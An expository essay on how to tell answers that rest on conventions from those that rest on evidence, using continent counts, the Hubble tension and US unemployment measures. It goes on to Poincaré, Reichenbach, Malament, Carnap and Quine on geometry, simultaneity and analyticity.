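# Telling convention from evidence in science and in the answers of language models

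## What it means for an answer to depend on a convention

In the philosophy of science, a convention is a choice of definition, unit or category that a community adopts and that observation alone does not determine. The metre is a convention, and so is the rule a government uses to decide who is unemployed. An answer depends on a convention if it would change had the community chosen differently, even with the same observations. Other answers are in doubt because the evidence is incomplete or conflicting. People who confuse the two may collect data for a question that no data can settle, or dismiss as "just semantics" a question they could answer with a better telescope. People ask both kinds of question of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

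The number of continents depends on a convention. Schools in the United States, Britain and Australia generally teach seven. Schools in much of Latin America teach six, because they treat North and South America as one continent. Schools in Russia also teach six, but they join Europe to Asia and keep the Americas separate, so pupils can give the same number while counting different continents. Combining the Americas and leaving out uninhabited Antarctica gives five. A child in Chicago and a child in Mexico City could agree on every coastline and the width of the isthmus of Panama and still give different totals.

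The universe's expansion rate is a different kind of case. Distant galaxies recede from ours, and their speed increases with distance. The Hubble constant (H₀) expresses the present rate as the speed, in kilometres per second, that each megaparsec of distance adds (a megaparsec is about 3.26 million light years). Astronomers determine it in two main ways. The first is the distance ladder. They measure a few nearby distances by geometry, use these to calibrate stars of known brightness, and use those stars to calibrate supernovae visible much farther out. They then compare distance with speed. *Late Time Dynamical Dark Energy and the CMB-Distance Ladder Tension* (2026) gives a large collaboration's result from combining several such ladders, which is 73.5 ± 0.81 in these units.

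The second route starts from the cosmic microwave background, radiation that survives from the early universe. Cosmologists fit the standard six-parameter model of the universe to this radiation and read the present expansion rate, H₀, off the fitted model. The review *Hubble tension* (2026) points out that this method does not measure H₀ directly. Data from the Planck satellite give 67.36 ± 0.54.

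Now change the unit. Per million light years, the two rates become roughly 22.5 and 20.7. Both numbers have shrunk by the same factor, and so have their error bars. The size of the conflict is the gap divided by the combined error:

(73.5 − 67.36) / √(0.81² + 0.54²) ≈ 6.3

The conversion factor cancels from the numerator and denominator, so the ratio is 6.3 in every unit. The philosopher DiSalle writes in *Conventionalism* that it would be absurd to suppose that a particular system of units is true; a community chooses freely among equivalent systems, which differ only in convenience. Choosing a different unit therefore cannot reconcile the two camps.

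Further evidence might settle the conflict over the Hubble constant. *TDCOSMO 2026* (2026) uses an independent method. When a galaxy's gravity bends the light of an object behind it into several images, changes in the object's brightness reach the observer at different times in each image, and astronomers can calculate a distance from the delays. The method is not yet precise enough to settle the matter by itself, but the researchers also combined it with other methods, leaving out the distance ladder in some combinations, to test whether a hidden error in one method could be producing the conflict. *Distance-Ladder Measurements of the Hubble Constant* (2026) lists what the ladder still needs to give a reliable value to within one percent, including larger samples of calibrating objects and cross-checks between different kinds of star.

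Astronomers also disagree about where the split lies. The usual description contrasts measurements of the late, nearby universe with inferences from the early universe. In *Dissecting the Hubble tension*, Pantos and Perivolaropoulos (2026) instead sorted 88 measurements by whether they used the distance ladder. None of the 88 relied on the early-universe length scale used in the usual microwave-background inference. The 30 distance-ladder measurements averaged 72.73 ± 0.39 and the other 58 averaged 69.37 ± 0.34, so they argue that the real division is between the ladder and everything else. This grouping is slightly conventional, since it involves a choice of categories. But the two averages still differ by 6.5 times their combined error, and the grouping leads to a hypothesis that astronomers can check, that the ladder contains an unrecognized error, or the standard model is wrong, or both.

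The official unemployment rate in the United States combines a convention about whom to count with evidence from a monthly survey of households. It is the number of unemployed people divided by the labor force. According to the notes to the St. Louis Fed's *Total Unemployed, Plus All Persons Marginally Attached to the Labor Force*, the labor force data cover people aged 16 and over in the 50 states or the District of Columbia who are not on active military duty or living in institutions such as prisons and homes for the aged. For November 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *The Employment Situation* (2026) an official rate of 4.0%, or 6.9 million people. Another 5.5 million wanted a job, but the Bureau did not count them as unemployed because they had not actively looked for work in the previous four weeks or could not have taken a job. It counted as employed 4.5 million people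 who wanted full-time work but had only part-time work.

The Bureau publishes five other rates alongside the official one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A-15. Alternative measures of labor underutilization* (2026) gives these seasonally adjusted values for May 2026:

| Measure | Who counts | Rate, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| U-1 | People unemployed for 15 weeks or longer | 1.8% |
| U-2 | People who lost a job or completed a temporary one | 2.0% |
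| U-3 (official) | All unemployed people | 4.3% |
| U-4 | U-3 plus "discouraged workers", who have stopped looking for a reason to do with the job market | 4.6% |
| U-5 | U-4 plus everyone else who wants work, is available and has looked in the past 12 months | 5.3% |
| U-6 (broadest) | U-5 plus people working part time who want full-time work | 8.1% |

From U-4 onward, the Bureau also adds the extra non-workers to the labor force it divides by. Applying the U-6 formula to the rounded November counts (6.9 million unemployed, 1.5 million who had looked for work in the past year but not the past month, and 4.5 million in unwanted part-time work) gives 12.9 million out of 172 million, or about 7.5%. The same November survey therefore gives a rate of 4.0% or roughly 7.5%, depending on the formula.

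### Changing the definition, then the evidence

The basic test treats an answer as the result of a set of observations and a definition. We keep every observation fixed and replace the definition with another that some community accepts. If the answer changes, it depends on a convention. We then restore the original definition and vary the observations to see whether the answer depends on the evidence.

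The number of continents changes with the convention, as does the number of planets, which dropped by one when astronomers adopted a definition that leaves out Pluto. The conflict over the expansion rate does not change with the convention, but new measurements could end it. The unemployment rate depends on both convention and evidence. The table above shows the effect of changing the definition, and the rate for November 2025 shows the effect of evidence. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first published that rate as 4.6%, then gave it as 4.5% in a release a year later, because it had revised its seasonal adjustment but not its definition. The correction was larger in its separate survey of employers, where late replies and recalculated seasonal factors cut the estimated job gain for September 2026 from 60,000 to 3,000 with no change in the definition of a job.

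In the published figures, the American labor force shrank by about a million people between November 2025 and November 2026. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, argues that it probably grew. Each January the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopts new population estimates from the Census Bureau but doesn't revise the earlier months, which puts an artificial step in the series. In an experimental BLS series that also applies the new estimates to earlier months, the labor force rose by 337,000. Leaving the earlier months unrevised is a convention, and here it seems to have created the published decline. Both series define the labor force as people working or looking for work, and how many such people there were is still a question of fact. Berger allows that the next population estimates could reverse the answer again.

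The test needs three qualifications. First, the alternative definition must be "accepted", meaning that people really use it. If any redefinition were allowed, every answer would fail the test. For example, the world would have millions of continents if teapots counted as continents. The result therefore depends on which communities one considers, and there is no sharp rule for how many people must use a definition before it counts as accepted.

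Whether an answer depends on a convention also varies with what counts as the answer. The number 67 alone depends on the unit, but "67 kilometres per second per megaparsec" does not, because "20.7 kilometres per second per million light years" expresses the same rate, apart from rounding. Anyone who compares only the digits will find conventions everywhere in physics, but most of them are harmless.

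The last qualification is harder. Cosmologists who replace the standard model with a rival can get a different H₀ from the same microwave data. On the ordinary view, this does not mean that the Planck value depends on a convention, because a model consists of claims about the world that later observations can count against. If dark energy (whatever drives the acceleration of the expansion) has changed over time, a model that keeps it constant is mistaken. A school system that counts the Americas as one continent has only chosen a definition. The test therefore allows only changes of definition, and whoever applies it must already be able to tell a definition from a hypothesis.

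### Ambiguity, vagueness, missing facts and values

A question can also have several defensible answers because it is ambiguous. "How far is the bank?" has one answer if "bank" means a river bank and another if it means a financial institution. Ambiguity formally passes the test, since changing the meaning changes the answer. But the two meanings are not rival rules for the same job, and the speaker almost certainly had one of them in mind, so asking her which she meant settles the matter. A person who asks how many continents there are may have no particular list in mind. The distinction between ambiguity and convention is not perfectly sharp, since one could also describe "continent" as a word with several closely related senses, though describing it that way would make little difference.

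A term is vague when it has no sharp boundary. "Tall" is vague because nobody has set the height at which a man becomes tall, so it is unclear whether a man of 178 centimetres qualifies. The continents are a different case, because several communities have each drawn their own boundaries. Conventions often remove vagueness. For example, "looking for work" is vague until a statistical office decides that the search must have taken place within the past four weeks.

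Other questions leave out a fact about the person asking. "Can I take this painkiller?" may have one answer for a healthy adult and another for someone with kidney disease. The answer depends on the patient's medical history, not on a choice of definition, so only one answer remains once the doctor knows that history.

People who agree on everything else can still disagree about values. Two economists may use the same definition of unemployment, trust the same survey and make the same forecast, but disagree about whether the central bank should accept higher unemployment to bring inflation down, because they weigh the harms differently.

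Real questions often combine these. *Verbal disputes*, a University of Hong Kong teaching page on critical thinking, describes two teachers who argue over the best student in the class. One means the student with the highest average grade and the other means the student with the most A grades, so both can be right. But if the school has only one prize to give, the teachers must choose a definition, and the page advises considering what the definition is for. That choice involves values, because schools that want to reward consistency and schools that want to reward brilliance have reason to choose differently.

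### Arbitrary and well-motivated conventions

The teachers' problem also shows that a convention need not be arbitrary, though some nearly are. People drive on the left in Britain and on the right in France, and either side works as long as everyone on the same road uses the same one. Even here, reasons to prefer one side can develop later, since a country whose neighbours all drive on the right has some reason to do the same.

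Other conventions are justified by their usefulness. The official unemployment rate, U-3, leaves out retired people and full-time students who do not want a job, and a measure that included them would be a poor guide to how hard it is to find work. A broader measure, U-6, is useful to somebody who wants to know how much more work people would do if they could get it. People can give good reasons why a definition suits a purpose badly, but, at least on the plain view, they cannot discover by observation that U-3 is the true rate and U-6 a false one.

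An answer that depends on a convention is not subjective, because once the convention is fixed, the facts determine whether the answer is correct. A driver who keeps right in London is on the wrong side of the road. On the official definition, American unemployment in November 2026 was 4.0%, subject to the survey's margin of error, and someone who put it at 9% on that definition would be wrong. They could not defend the figure by saying that unemployment is a matter of definition, since even the broadest of the six official measures was below 9%.

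All of this assumes that the observations can stay the same while the definition changes. That seems reasonable for the continents. It is less obvious for unemployment, because interviewers' questions about a person's search for work depend partly on the definitions, and a country with other definitions might have gathered other observations. DiSalle also describes a more ambitious claim, first worked out by philosophers for geometry, that scientific theories themselves rest on conventional choices, and not only their units. So the first question is whether convention and evidence can be separated at all, or only in easy cases.

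The second question is practical. Should a language model tell the reader whether its answer rests on a convention or on evidence? A model asked how many continents there are can reply "seven" and stop, or add that other school systems count differently. If asked how fast the universe is expanding, it can give one figure or report that two methods produce conflicting ones.

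## The view that some scientific statements are conventions

Units of measurement are conventions, and conventionalists hold that some statements that look like discoveries about the world are conventions too. Their original example was geometry. Euclid assumed that exactly one parallel to a straight line runs through any point outside it, and mathematicians tried for centuries to prove this from his other axioms. In the early nineteenth century, Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai each worked out a geometry with many parallels and found no contradiction. Bernhard Riemann later described a geometry with no parallels. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees in Euclid's geometry, less in Lobachevsky's and more in Riemann's. These alternatives raised the question of which geometry is true of the space we live in.

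In *Science and Hypothesis* (1902), the French mathematician Henri Poincaré argued that the axioms of geometry are conventions, or "definitions in disguise", which settle what we mean by "straight line" and "distance". On this view, asking whether Euclid's geometry is true is like asking whether the metric system is true, and experience can only show that one geometry is more convenient than another. Poincaré rejected the philosopher Immanuel Kant's view that the mind imposes Euclid's axioms on everything we perceive, because nobody could then have built a geometry that denies one of them, as Lobachevsky had. He also rejected the view that we learn the axioms from experiment, because geometry would then always be open to revision. It would also already be false, since its figures move without changing shape and no real solid is perfectly rigid.

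Poincaré supported the comparison with the metric system by giving a kind of dictionary that translates Lobachevsky's geometry into Euclid's. The comparison needed support because switching from kilometres to miles changes only the numbers, whereas the two geometries seem to contradict each other about triangles. The dictionary uses the space above a flat plane. Lobachevsky's "line" becomes a circle that meets the plane at right angles, his "plane" becomes a sphere that meets it at right angles, and his "distance" becomes a certain logarithm. Every theorem of Lobachevsky's then becomes a theorem of Euclid's about circles and spheres, so Lobachevsky's geometry is as free of contradiction as Euclid's. The dictionary also suggests that two people could describe the same physical facts in either geometry, and Poincaré invented a world to show how.

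### A world in which everything shrinks

The world lies inside a large sphere of radius R. The centre is hottest and the edge is at absolute zero. At a distance r from the centre, the absolute temperature is proportional to R² − r². The length of every body is proportional to its temperature, whatever its material, and bodies reach the temperature of their surroundings instantly. A ruler that is one metre long at the centre therefore has a length, in metres, of

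1 − r²/R²

at distance r. At r = 0.9R this is 1 − 0.81, so the ruler has 0.19 of its central length.

Suppose that R is 1,000 metres as an outsider would measure it, and that an inhabitant walks outward from the centre, laying the ruler end over end. A short stretch dr of the outsider's distance takes dr/(1 − r²/R²) rulers. Adding up the stretches gives the number of rulers from the centre to r:

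N = (R/2) × ln[(R + r)/(R − r)]

As r approaches R, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and N grows without limit. The inhabitants' legs shrink along with their rulers, so their steps keep getting shorter and they never reach the edge. Their world is therefore infinite to them, though an outsider sees a finite ball.

They can also measure circles around the centre. For the outsider, the circumference is always 2πr. The inhabitants need more rulers than that, because the rulers on the circle have shrunk. The rulers along the diameter have shrunk too, but less on average, because most of them lie nearer the warm centre. The ratio of circumference to diameter therefore rises above π:

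| Outsider's distance from the centre | Length of the ruler there | Rulers from the centre | Circumference ÷ diameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.99 m | 100 | 3.16 |
| 500 m | 0.75 m | 549 | 3.81 |
| 900 m | 0.19 m | 1,472 | 10.1 |
| 990 m | 0.02 m | 2,647 | 59 |
| 999 m | 0.002 m | 3,800 | 413 |

These are the values that Lobachevsky's geometry predicts for a space with the same negative curvature everywhere. Inhabitants who measured only small circles would get a ratio very close to π and might think Euclid was right.

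Poincaré added a rule about light to prevent the inhabitants from discovering the shrinking by looking along a straight line. The refractive index is inversely proportional to R² − r², so light slows down in the same proportion as rulers shrink and takes the same time to cross a ruler anywhere. Light follows the quickest path, which is therefore also the path that takes the fewest rulers. To an outsider this path is an arc of a circle, but the inhabitants call it straight because it is the shortest route they can measure. Touch does not reveal the shrinking either, since parts of bodies that were in contact stay in contact.

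Two physicists in this world could disagree. One holds that space is infinite and curved, that rulers keep their length and that light travels in straight lines. The other holds that space is flat, that the world is a finite ball, that rulers shrink and that light bends. Each can translate the other's predictions into their own terms, so both expect the same count of rulers and the same view through every telescope, and no observation can favour either of them.

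Poincaré thought our own situation was the same, and challenged anyone to describe an experiment that fits Euclid's geometry but cannot fit Lobachevsky's. The most promising candidate was measuring parallax, the small shift in a star's apparent position as the Earth goes round the Sun. In Euclid's geometry the shift shrinks towards zero for very distant stars. In Lobachevsky's it stays above some minimum, and in Riemann's it can be negative. But astronomers who found such a minimum could either give up Euclid's geometry or decide that light does not travel in straight lines, and Poincaré expected everyone to prefer the second option.

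His reason was that we can learn from experiments how bodies behave towards one another, but never how they relate to space itself. If the heated sphere also contained solids that hardly expand with heat, measurements with these would fit Euclid's geometry, while measurements with ordinary solids in the same place would fit Lobachevsky's. Nobody would conclude that space had both geometries. He wrote that adding more experiments would not help, just as measuring every piece of wood in a ship would not reveal the captain's age.

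### What "equal length" means

However, the solids that hardly expand would give the inhabitants a reason to suspect that something was acting on the others. The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach built a general distinction on this point in *The Philosophy of Space & Time* (1958; first published in German in 1928). Real heat expands copper and wood by different amounts, so surveyors who compared copper rods with wooden ones would get two geometries and could infer that heat was at work. A thermometer works only because mercury expands more than the glass around it. Reichenbach called influences that act differently on different materials differential forces. A universal force affects every material in the same way, and no wall can block it. Heat in Poincaré's original sphere behaves like a universal force, which is why a thermometer there would give the same reading everywhere.

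Reichenbach's own example has two surfaces, one above the other. The upper one is a huge sheet of glass, flat except for a hemispherical hump in the middle. The lower one is a flat, opaque plane. Light shines straight down, so objects on the glass cast shadows on the plane. People on the glass can discover their hump by measuring. People also live on the plane, where a universal force stretches or shrinks everything, including their bodies, to match the shadows of the corresponding objects above. They get the same measurements as the people on the glass and conclude that they also live on a surface with a hump.

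We described their surface as flat, but the measurements alone would equally allow us to say that the plane has the real hump and the glass an illusory one. Reichenbach concluded that the question of whether these people are wrong is incomplete. To compare distances in two places, people carry a rod from one to the other, but they cannot check whether it kept its length on the way, because any second rod would have changed with it. They first have to decide what "equal length" means. Reichenbach called such a decision a coordinative definition, a rule that ties a theoretical term to a physical object or procedure. The usual rule is that two distances are equal if the same solid rod fits both, after corrections for differential forces such as heat. Reichenbach's later essay *The Philosophical Significance of the Theory of Relativity* mentions a stranger rule, on which a rod counts as twice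 as long after its first move and three times as long after its second. This rule would make physics very complicated, but no measurement could show it to be false.

This led Reichenbach to correct Poincaré. The choice of geometry is arbitrary only until someone defines "equal length". Once people adopt the rule about solid rods, they can measure which geometry holds, and the answer might differ from one part of the universe to another. "Space is curved" is therefore like "Chicago is to the left of New York", which is neither true nor false until one says from where. Seen from Washington, it is true. Similarly, the number 67 in the previous section depends on the choice of unit only until the unit is given. Reichenbach's version seems better to me because it keeps what Poincaré got right and also explains why physicists can learn something by measuring the shape of space.

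He also found a limit to the freedom of choice. Suppose that measurements with rods show a closed, spherical space. Describing that space as flat means placing at least one of its points infinitely far away, much as a flat map of the whole globe can do with the North Pole. A light signal passing through that point would cover an infinite distance in a finite time. Anyone who requires causes to spread continuously and at finite speed must therefore reject the flat description. This problem does not arise for the heated sphere, because nothing in it ever reaches the edge.

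Poincaré predicted that physicists would always keep Euclidean geometry, but they adopted Einstein's general theory of relativity, which describes gravity as curvature of space and time. The theory's success does not by itself refute conventionalism, since Poincaré could reply that curved geometry had proved more convenient. Reichenbach reconciled it with conventionalism differently. *'Geometrization of Physics' Vs. 'Physicalization of Geometry'*, by Giovanelli, explains that Reichenbach saw gravitation as a universal effect on all kinds of measuring instruments. Once physicists choose to treat the instruments as free from deforming forces, the measurements determine a single geometry, which is generally curved.

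Many philosophers still think that relativity ended the debate. Roberto Torretti argued that it made geometry a physical field governed by testable laws, leaving nothing to stipulate. *Reconsidering Conventionalism*, a recent defence of Poincaré's position, replies that the choice stays open as long as some rival theory with a different geometry makes the same predictions. Reichenbach counted such rivals as one theory in different words, so for him choosing between them was like choosing between feet and yards. *Reconsidering Conventionalism* treats them as different theories and declines to call either geometry true. It also admits that its position could fail if simplicity turned out to be evidence of truth, or if a later and better theory contained one of the rivals and excluded the other. Future physics could therefore refute conventionalism about geometry, but nobody would say the same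 of the view that the metre is a convention.

### Simultaneity at a distance

Reichenbach treated time in the same way. Suppose two clocks, A and B, are at rest relative to each other and 300,000 kilometres apart, a distance light covers in about a second. A flash leaves A at time t₁. A mirror at B reflects it straight back, and it returns to A at t₃, two seconds after it left by the clock at A. What time was it at A when the flash reached B?

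Einstein's first paper on relativity, in 1905, placed the reflection halfway between departure and return. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conventionality of Simultaneity*, this amounts to assuming that light travels equally fast in both directions. Reichenbach wrote a more general rule, in which t_B is the time to assign to the reflection:

t_B = t₁ + ε(t₃ − t₁), where 0 < ε < 1

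The limits on ε exist because no signal travels faster than light. A signal that left A before t₁ could have reached B in time to affect the reflection, so those moments are earlier than the reflection. The reflection could affect anything that happens at A after t₃, so those moments are later. No signal can connect the reflection with the moments at A between t₁ and t₃, and Reichenbach held that we may call any one of them simultaneous with it. If signals could travel arbitrarily fast, as physicists before Einstein could suppose, this interval would shrink to a single moment, leaving no choice. The length of the interval is therefore a physical fact, and on Reichenbach's view only the choice of a moment within it is a convention.

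The one-way speeds of light follow from ε. If d is the distance between the clocks and c is the round-trip speed of light, the round trip takes 2d/c. The outward journey takes the fraction ε of that time and the return takes the rest, so

outward speed = d ÷ (ε × 2d/c) = c/(2ε)

return speed = d ÷ ((1 − ε) × 2d/c) = c/(2(1 − ε))

With t₁ = 0 and t₃ = 2 seconds, the two choices compare as follows:

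| | ε = 1/2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the reflection | 1 second | 0.6 seconds |
| Duration of the return | 1 second | 1.4 seconds |
| Outward speed of light | 300,000 km/s | 500,000 km/s |
| Return speed of light | 300,000 km/s | about 214,000 km/s |
| Average over the round trip | 300,000 km/s | 300,000 km/s |

The figure of 500,000 kilometres per second is the speed of the light itself under a different way of setting the clock at B, so it does not mean that anything has overtaken a beam of light.

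Both clocks here are at rest, whereas the better-known relativity of simultaneity concerns observers who move relative to one another. Reichenbach insisted that the point has nothing to do with anyone's perspective.

Timing a flash from A to B can't show which speed is right, because it requires a clock at B that already agrees with the one at A, and setting that clock means choosing ε. Physicists have proposed cleverer methods. In one, an explosive charge midway between A and B throws two equal fragments apart. Conservation of momentum implies that they fly off at equal speeds, so they should arrive at the same moment. The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected that the usual law of momentum already refers to one-way speeds. If the clocks are set with ε = 0.3, the fragments have unequal speeds and the law takes an unfamiliar form, but it describes the same collisions and explosions. According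 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Winnie reformulated all of special relativity in this way for any value of ε.

Another method is to set a third clock at A and carry it very slowly to B. In the limit of zero speed, this gives the same result as ε = 1/2. Brian Ellis and Peter Bowman argued in 1967 that the agreement between two such different methods is a good physical reason to prefer the standard setting, and that Reichenbach's thesis is therefore either trivial or false. Winnie replied that the slow clock and the light signal agree whatever value of ε one uses to describe them, so their agreement cannot pick out one value. I think Winnie is right about what the experiment can prove. But Ellis and Bowman have a point, because a setting that two independent procedures produce naturally is much less arbitrary than the side of the road people drive on.

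Rynasiewicz (2001), in *Reichenbach's Epsilon Definition of Simultaneity in Historical and Philosophical Perspective*, finds no sign that Reichenbach considered unusual values of ε that do not change the behaviour of light in special relativity. Reichenbach seems to have thought that unusual values would lead to a different physics of light and more complicated laws of matter. The version that philosophers now debate, in which every value of ε describes the same physics, is partly the work of others.

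### Malament's theorem

The strongest mathematical challenge came from the philosopher David Malament (1977), in *Causal Theories of Time and the Conventionality of Simultaneity*. He was responding to Adolf Grünbaum, who had defended Reichenbach's conclusion with two premises. The first was that a relation in time is factual only if one can define it from causal connectibility, meaning which pairs of events a particle or a flash of light could link. The second was that nobody can define simultaneity uniquely this way. Malament proved that, on a natural reading, the second premise is false.

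Take an observer who moves without accelerating, and look for a relation that could serve as "simultaneous for this observer". Malament set three conditions:

1. One can define the relation from causal connectibility and the observer's path alone. Any transformation that leaves both of these unchanged must therefore leave the relation unchanged.
2. It is an equivalence relation. In particular, if one event is simultaneous with a second and the second with a third, then the first is simultaneous with the third.
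3. It links at least one event on the observer's path to at least one event off it.

Only two relations satisfy all three. One is standard simultaneity, with ε = 1/2. The other is useless because it makes every event simultaneous with every other.

The reason can be seen in a diagram with time running upwards and the observer's path as a vertical line. With ε = 1/2, the events simultaneous with a given moment on the path form a flat, horizontal surface. With ε = 0.3 in every direction, they form a cone that opens upwards from that moment. Turning the diagram upside down does not affect which events a signal could link, so by condition 1 the relation must also include the cone's mirror image, which opens downwards. A later moment on the path has its own double cone. The upward cone from the earlier moment crosses the downward cone from the later one, and an event where they cross is simultaneous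 with both moments. By condition 2 the two moments are then simultaneous with each other, even though one comes after the other at the same place. The same reasoning makes all events simultaneous with one another. Only the flat surface avoids this result, because it is its own mirror image.

The argument depends on turning the diagram upside down. Sarkar and Stachel (1999) attacked this step in *Did Malament Prove the Non-Conventionality of Simultaneity in the Special Theory of Relativity?*, finding no physical justification for requiring simultaneity to stay the same when time is reversed. Without that requirement, upward cones from different moments fit inside one another like stacked paper cups and never cross. They used the extreme case, in which the sides of the cone are the paths of light rays. On one version, events are simultaneous if an observer at the tip of the cone sees them at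 the same moment. Einstein had considered that definition and rejected it because it depends on where the observer is. Reichenbach and Grünbaum would presumably have rejected it too, since it makes some causes simultaneous with their effects.

Grünbaum also kept his position. He questioned the requirement that simultaneity be an equivalence relation, and argued that the theorem gives each moving observer a different standard of simultaneity, which leaves as much freedom as the choice of ε does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the debate as far from settled.

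The theorem shows that ε = 1/2 is special, at least for anyone who accepts the reversal of time. But people who set their clocks using another value of ε don't make wrong predictions as a result, so by the test in the previous section simultaneity at a distance still depends on a convention. Whether there is also an unobservable truth about it depends on Grünbaum's first premise, which Malament doubted. Michael Friedman traces Reichenbach's view to the verificationist theory of meaning, on which a statement that no possible observation could check is neither true nor false. Someone who rejects that theory can accept every step about ε and still hold that light has a definite one-way speed that nobody can measure. The physicists in the heated sphere can make the same reply. Conventionalists therefore need an argument about meaning as well as one about measurement, and the argument about meaning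 is much weaker.

### Questions inside and outside a framework

Rudolf Carnap (1950), in *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, applied a similar division beyond physics. He examined what people mean when they ask whether numbers, properties or physical objects exist. He argued that to talk about any kind of thing, people need a linguistic framework, a set of expressions with rules for using and testing them. Internal questions are those asked within a framework. For example, people can answer "Is there a white piece of paper on my desk?" by looking, within the framework of everyday objects, and "Is there a prime number greater than a hundred?" by calculation, within the framework of numbers.

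External questions, such as whether numbers really exist, concern the framework as a whole. Carnap thought nobody had given these a clear meaning as questions of fact. He could think of no evidence that a believer in numbers and a sceptic would both accept as relevant, and until they named some, he would treat their dispute as a "pseudo-question". They can sensibly discuss only whether to use the language of numbers. That is a practical decision, and the only way to judge it is by how well the language serves its purpose.

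Facts still bear on the decision. Carnap's example was the system of coordinates that physicists use for points in space and time. Every measurement yields a rational number (a fraction), so physicists could in principle do without irrational numbers such as √2. But they would then have no number for the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1, and the mathematics would become very awkward. They use irrational numbers almost entirely for simplicity. Experience has more influence on the decision to use three dimensions of space. Carnap allowed that if people reliably saw a ball leave a sealed box, a fourth dimension might become advisable. But he thought the success of a framework was only a reason to use it, not evidence that it is true.

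Philosophers still argue about what a framework is. Broughton (2021), in *Carnapian frameworks*, examines the proposal that it is a natural language such as English. Carnap was concerned with what exists, but his distinction between internal and external questions also fits the unemployment figures well. Whether the official American rate was 4.0% in November 2026 is an internal question, which can be answered from the household survey. Whether newspapers should report the official rate or the broadest one is an external question.

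The cases between Carnap's extremes are the difficult ones. If a sealed box led physicists to adopt a fourth dimension, many people would say that they had discovered one, but Carnap has to call this a well-motivated change of language. W. V. Quine denied that there is a sharp line between the two descriptions, an objection discussed in the next section.

### What conventionalists did not claim

In her book *Conventionalism* (2006), the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem argues that Poincaré and Carnap wanted to stop people from mistaking stipulations for truths, which she calls "convention masquerading as truth". People often take conventionalism to be the view that a community can make a statement true by agreeing on it. She argues that this is almost the reverse of what Poincaré and Carnap meant, since neither thought that anyone could create truths by decree. They had little interest in conventions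 that everyone recognizes, such as a green light meaning "go". The axioms of geometry interested them because people had mistaken these conventions for truths for centuries.

Reichenbach held that physicists who choose ε = 1/2 for simultaneity have only defined how to set distant clocks. The misreading is that their choice makes it true that light travels equally fast in both directions. On Reichenbach's view, a textbook that reports the equal speeds as a measurement is wrong about what anyone has measured, even if the definition is sensible.

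Ben-Menahem also warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing conventionalism as a remark about the choice of words. It may turn out to be only that, but somebody first has to show that two apparently conflicting descriptions are equivalent. Poincaré did this for geometry with a dictionary that translates one geometry into another. The dictionary preserves the truth of sentences, as ordinary translation does, but changes the meanings of their words. For example, "straight line" in one geometry becomes "arc of a circle" in another.

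His countryman Pierre Duhem, a physicist, made a broader claim on different grounds. He argued that scientists typically test hypotheses in groups. If a prediction fails, they know that something in the group is wrong, but they cannot work out by logic alone which part to change, so they have to use their judgement. This argument applies to any science and does not require a dictionary for translating one theory into another. But its conclusion is less secure, because two theories that fit all the present evidence may still disagree about some future observation, whereas no observation can separate two descriptions that translate into each other completely. Ben-Menahem finds Poincaré's case for geometry convincing. She considers the extension to all of science rather speculative, because neither Duhem nor Quine, the philosophers' usual sources for it, showed that there will always be a rival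 theory that fits every possible observation.

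## The view that convention and fact cannot be separated

To test whether an answer depends on a convention, we change a definition and keep the observations fixed, so we must already know which statements are definitions. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1951) denied that anyone can separate definitions from factual statements in general. He attacked the distinction between analytic statements, which are true because of what their words mean, and synthetic statements, which are true because of how the world is. Carnap recognized that his separation between choosing a linguistic framework and answering questions inside it depends on this distinction.

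The truth of a statement depends on both language and the world. "Brutus killed Caesar" would be false if Brutus had stayed at home, and it would also be false if "killed" meant "fathered". The distinction rests on a further inference, that we can divide the truth of any statement into a part due to language and a part due to fact, and that in analytic statements the factual part is zero. Quine accepted that science as a whole depends on both, but he gave two arguments that it is nonsense to divide up single statements this way.

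### The circle of definitions

Quine at first accepted logical truths such as "No unmarried man is married", which stays true whatever "man" and "married" mean. His target was "No bachelor is married", which becomes that logical truth when we replace "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man". We could therefore explain what "analytic" means if we could explain what a synonym is.

Lexicographers define "bachelor" as "unmarried man" because they think people already use the two expressions with the same meaning. The dictionary entry therefore reports that they are synonyms without explaining what makes them synonyms.

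A better suggestion is that two expressions are synonyms if swapping them never turns a true sentence into a false one. But suppose every creature with a heart also has a kidney. In a simple language, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" would then pass the test, though they differ in meaning. The test separates them only if the language contains a word like "necessarily". "Necessarily, all bachelors are unmarried men" is true, whereas "Necessarily, all creatures with a heart have a kidney" is false. However, the test works only if "necessarily" means "analytically", which is the notion we were trying to explain.

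Carnap hoped to clarify analyticity with artificial languages whose written rules determine which statements are analytic. Quine replied that such rules pick out a set of statements in one language but don't explain what those statements share with the analytic statements of another. Calling the rules "semantical rules" adds another term that needs explaining.

He made an exception for new symbols invented purely as abbreviations, which are synonymous with the longer expressions because their inventors made them so. This exception is important because many scientific definitions begin in roughly this way.

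### Testing hypotheses in groups

One way out of the circle is to explain meaning by evidence. Two statements would mean the same if the same observations counted for and against both, and an analytic statement would be one that every observation confirmed. Quine's second argument was that observations don't count for or against single statements, only for or against statements taken together. He traced this view, called holism, mainly to Carnap's early work, but it resembles Pierre Duhem's narrower thesis that scientists test hypotheses in groups.

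Duhem's thesis concerns how scientists derive predictions. Nineteenth-century astronomers who predicted the path of Uranus used Newton's law of gravitation, but they also needed a list of the other planets, estimates of their masses and assumptions about their telescopes. If H is the hypothesis, A₁ to Aₙ are the other assumptions and O is the prediction, the reasoning is:

If H, A₁, A₂, … and Aₙ are all true, then O is true.

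Uranus strayed from its predicted path, so O was false. It follows only that at least one of the statements used to derive O was also false. Astronomers decided that the list of planets was incomplete, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, some of them again proposed an unseen planet, but nobody found it. Einstein's theory, which replaced Newton's law, eventually explained the orbit. The two failed predictions had the same logical form but needed different corrections.

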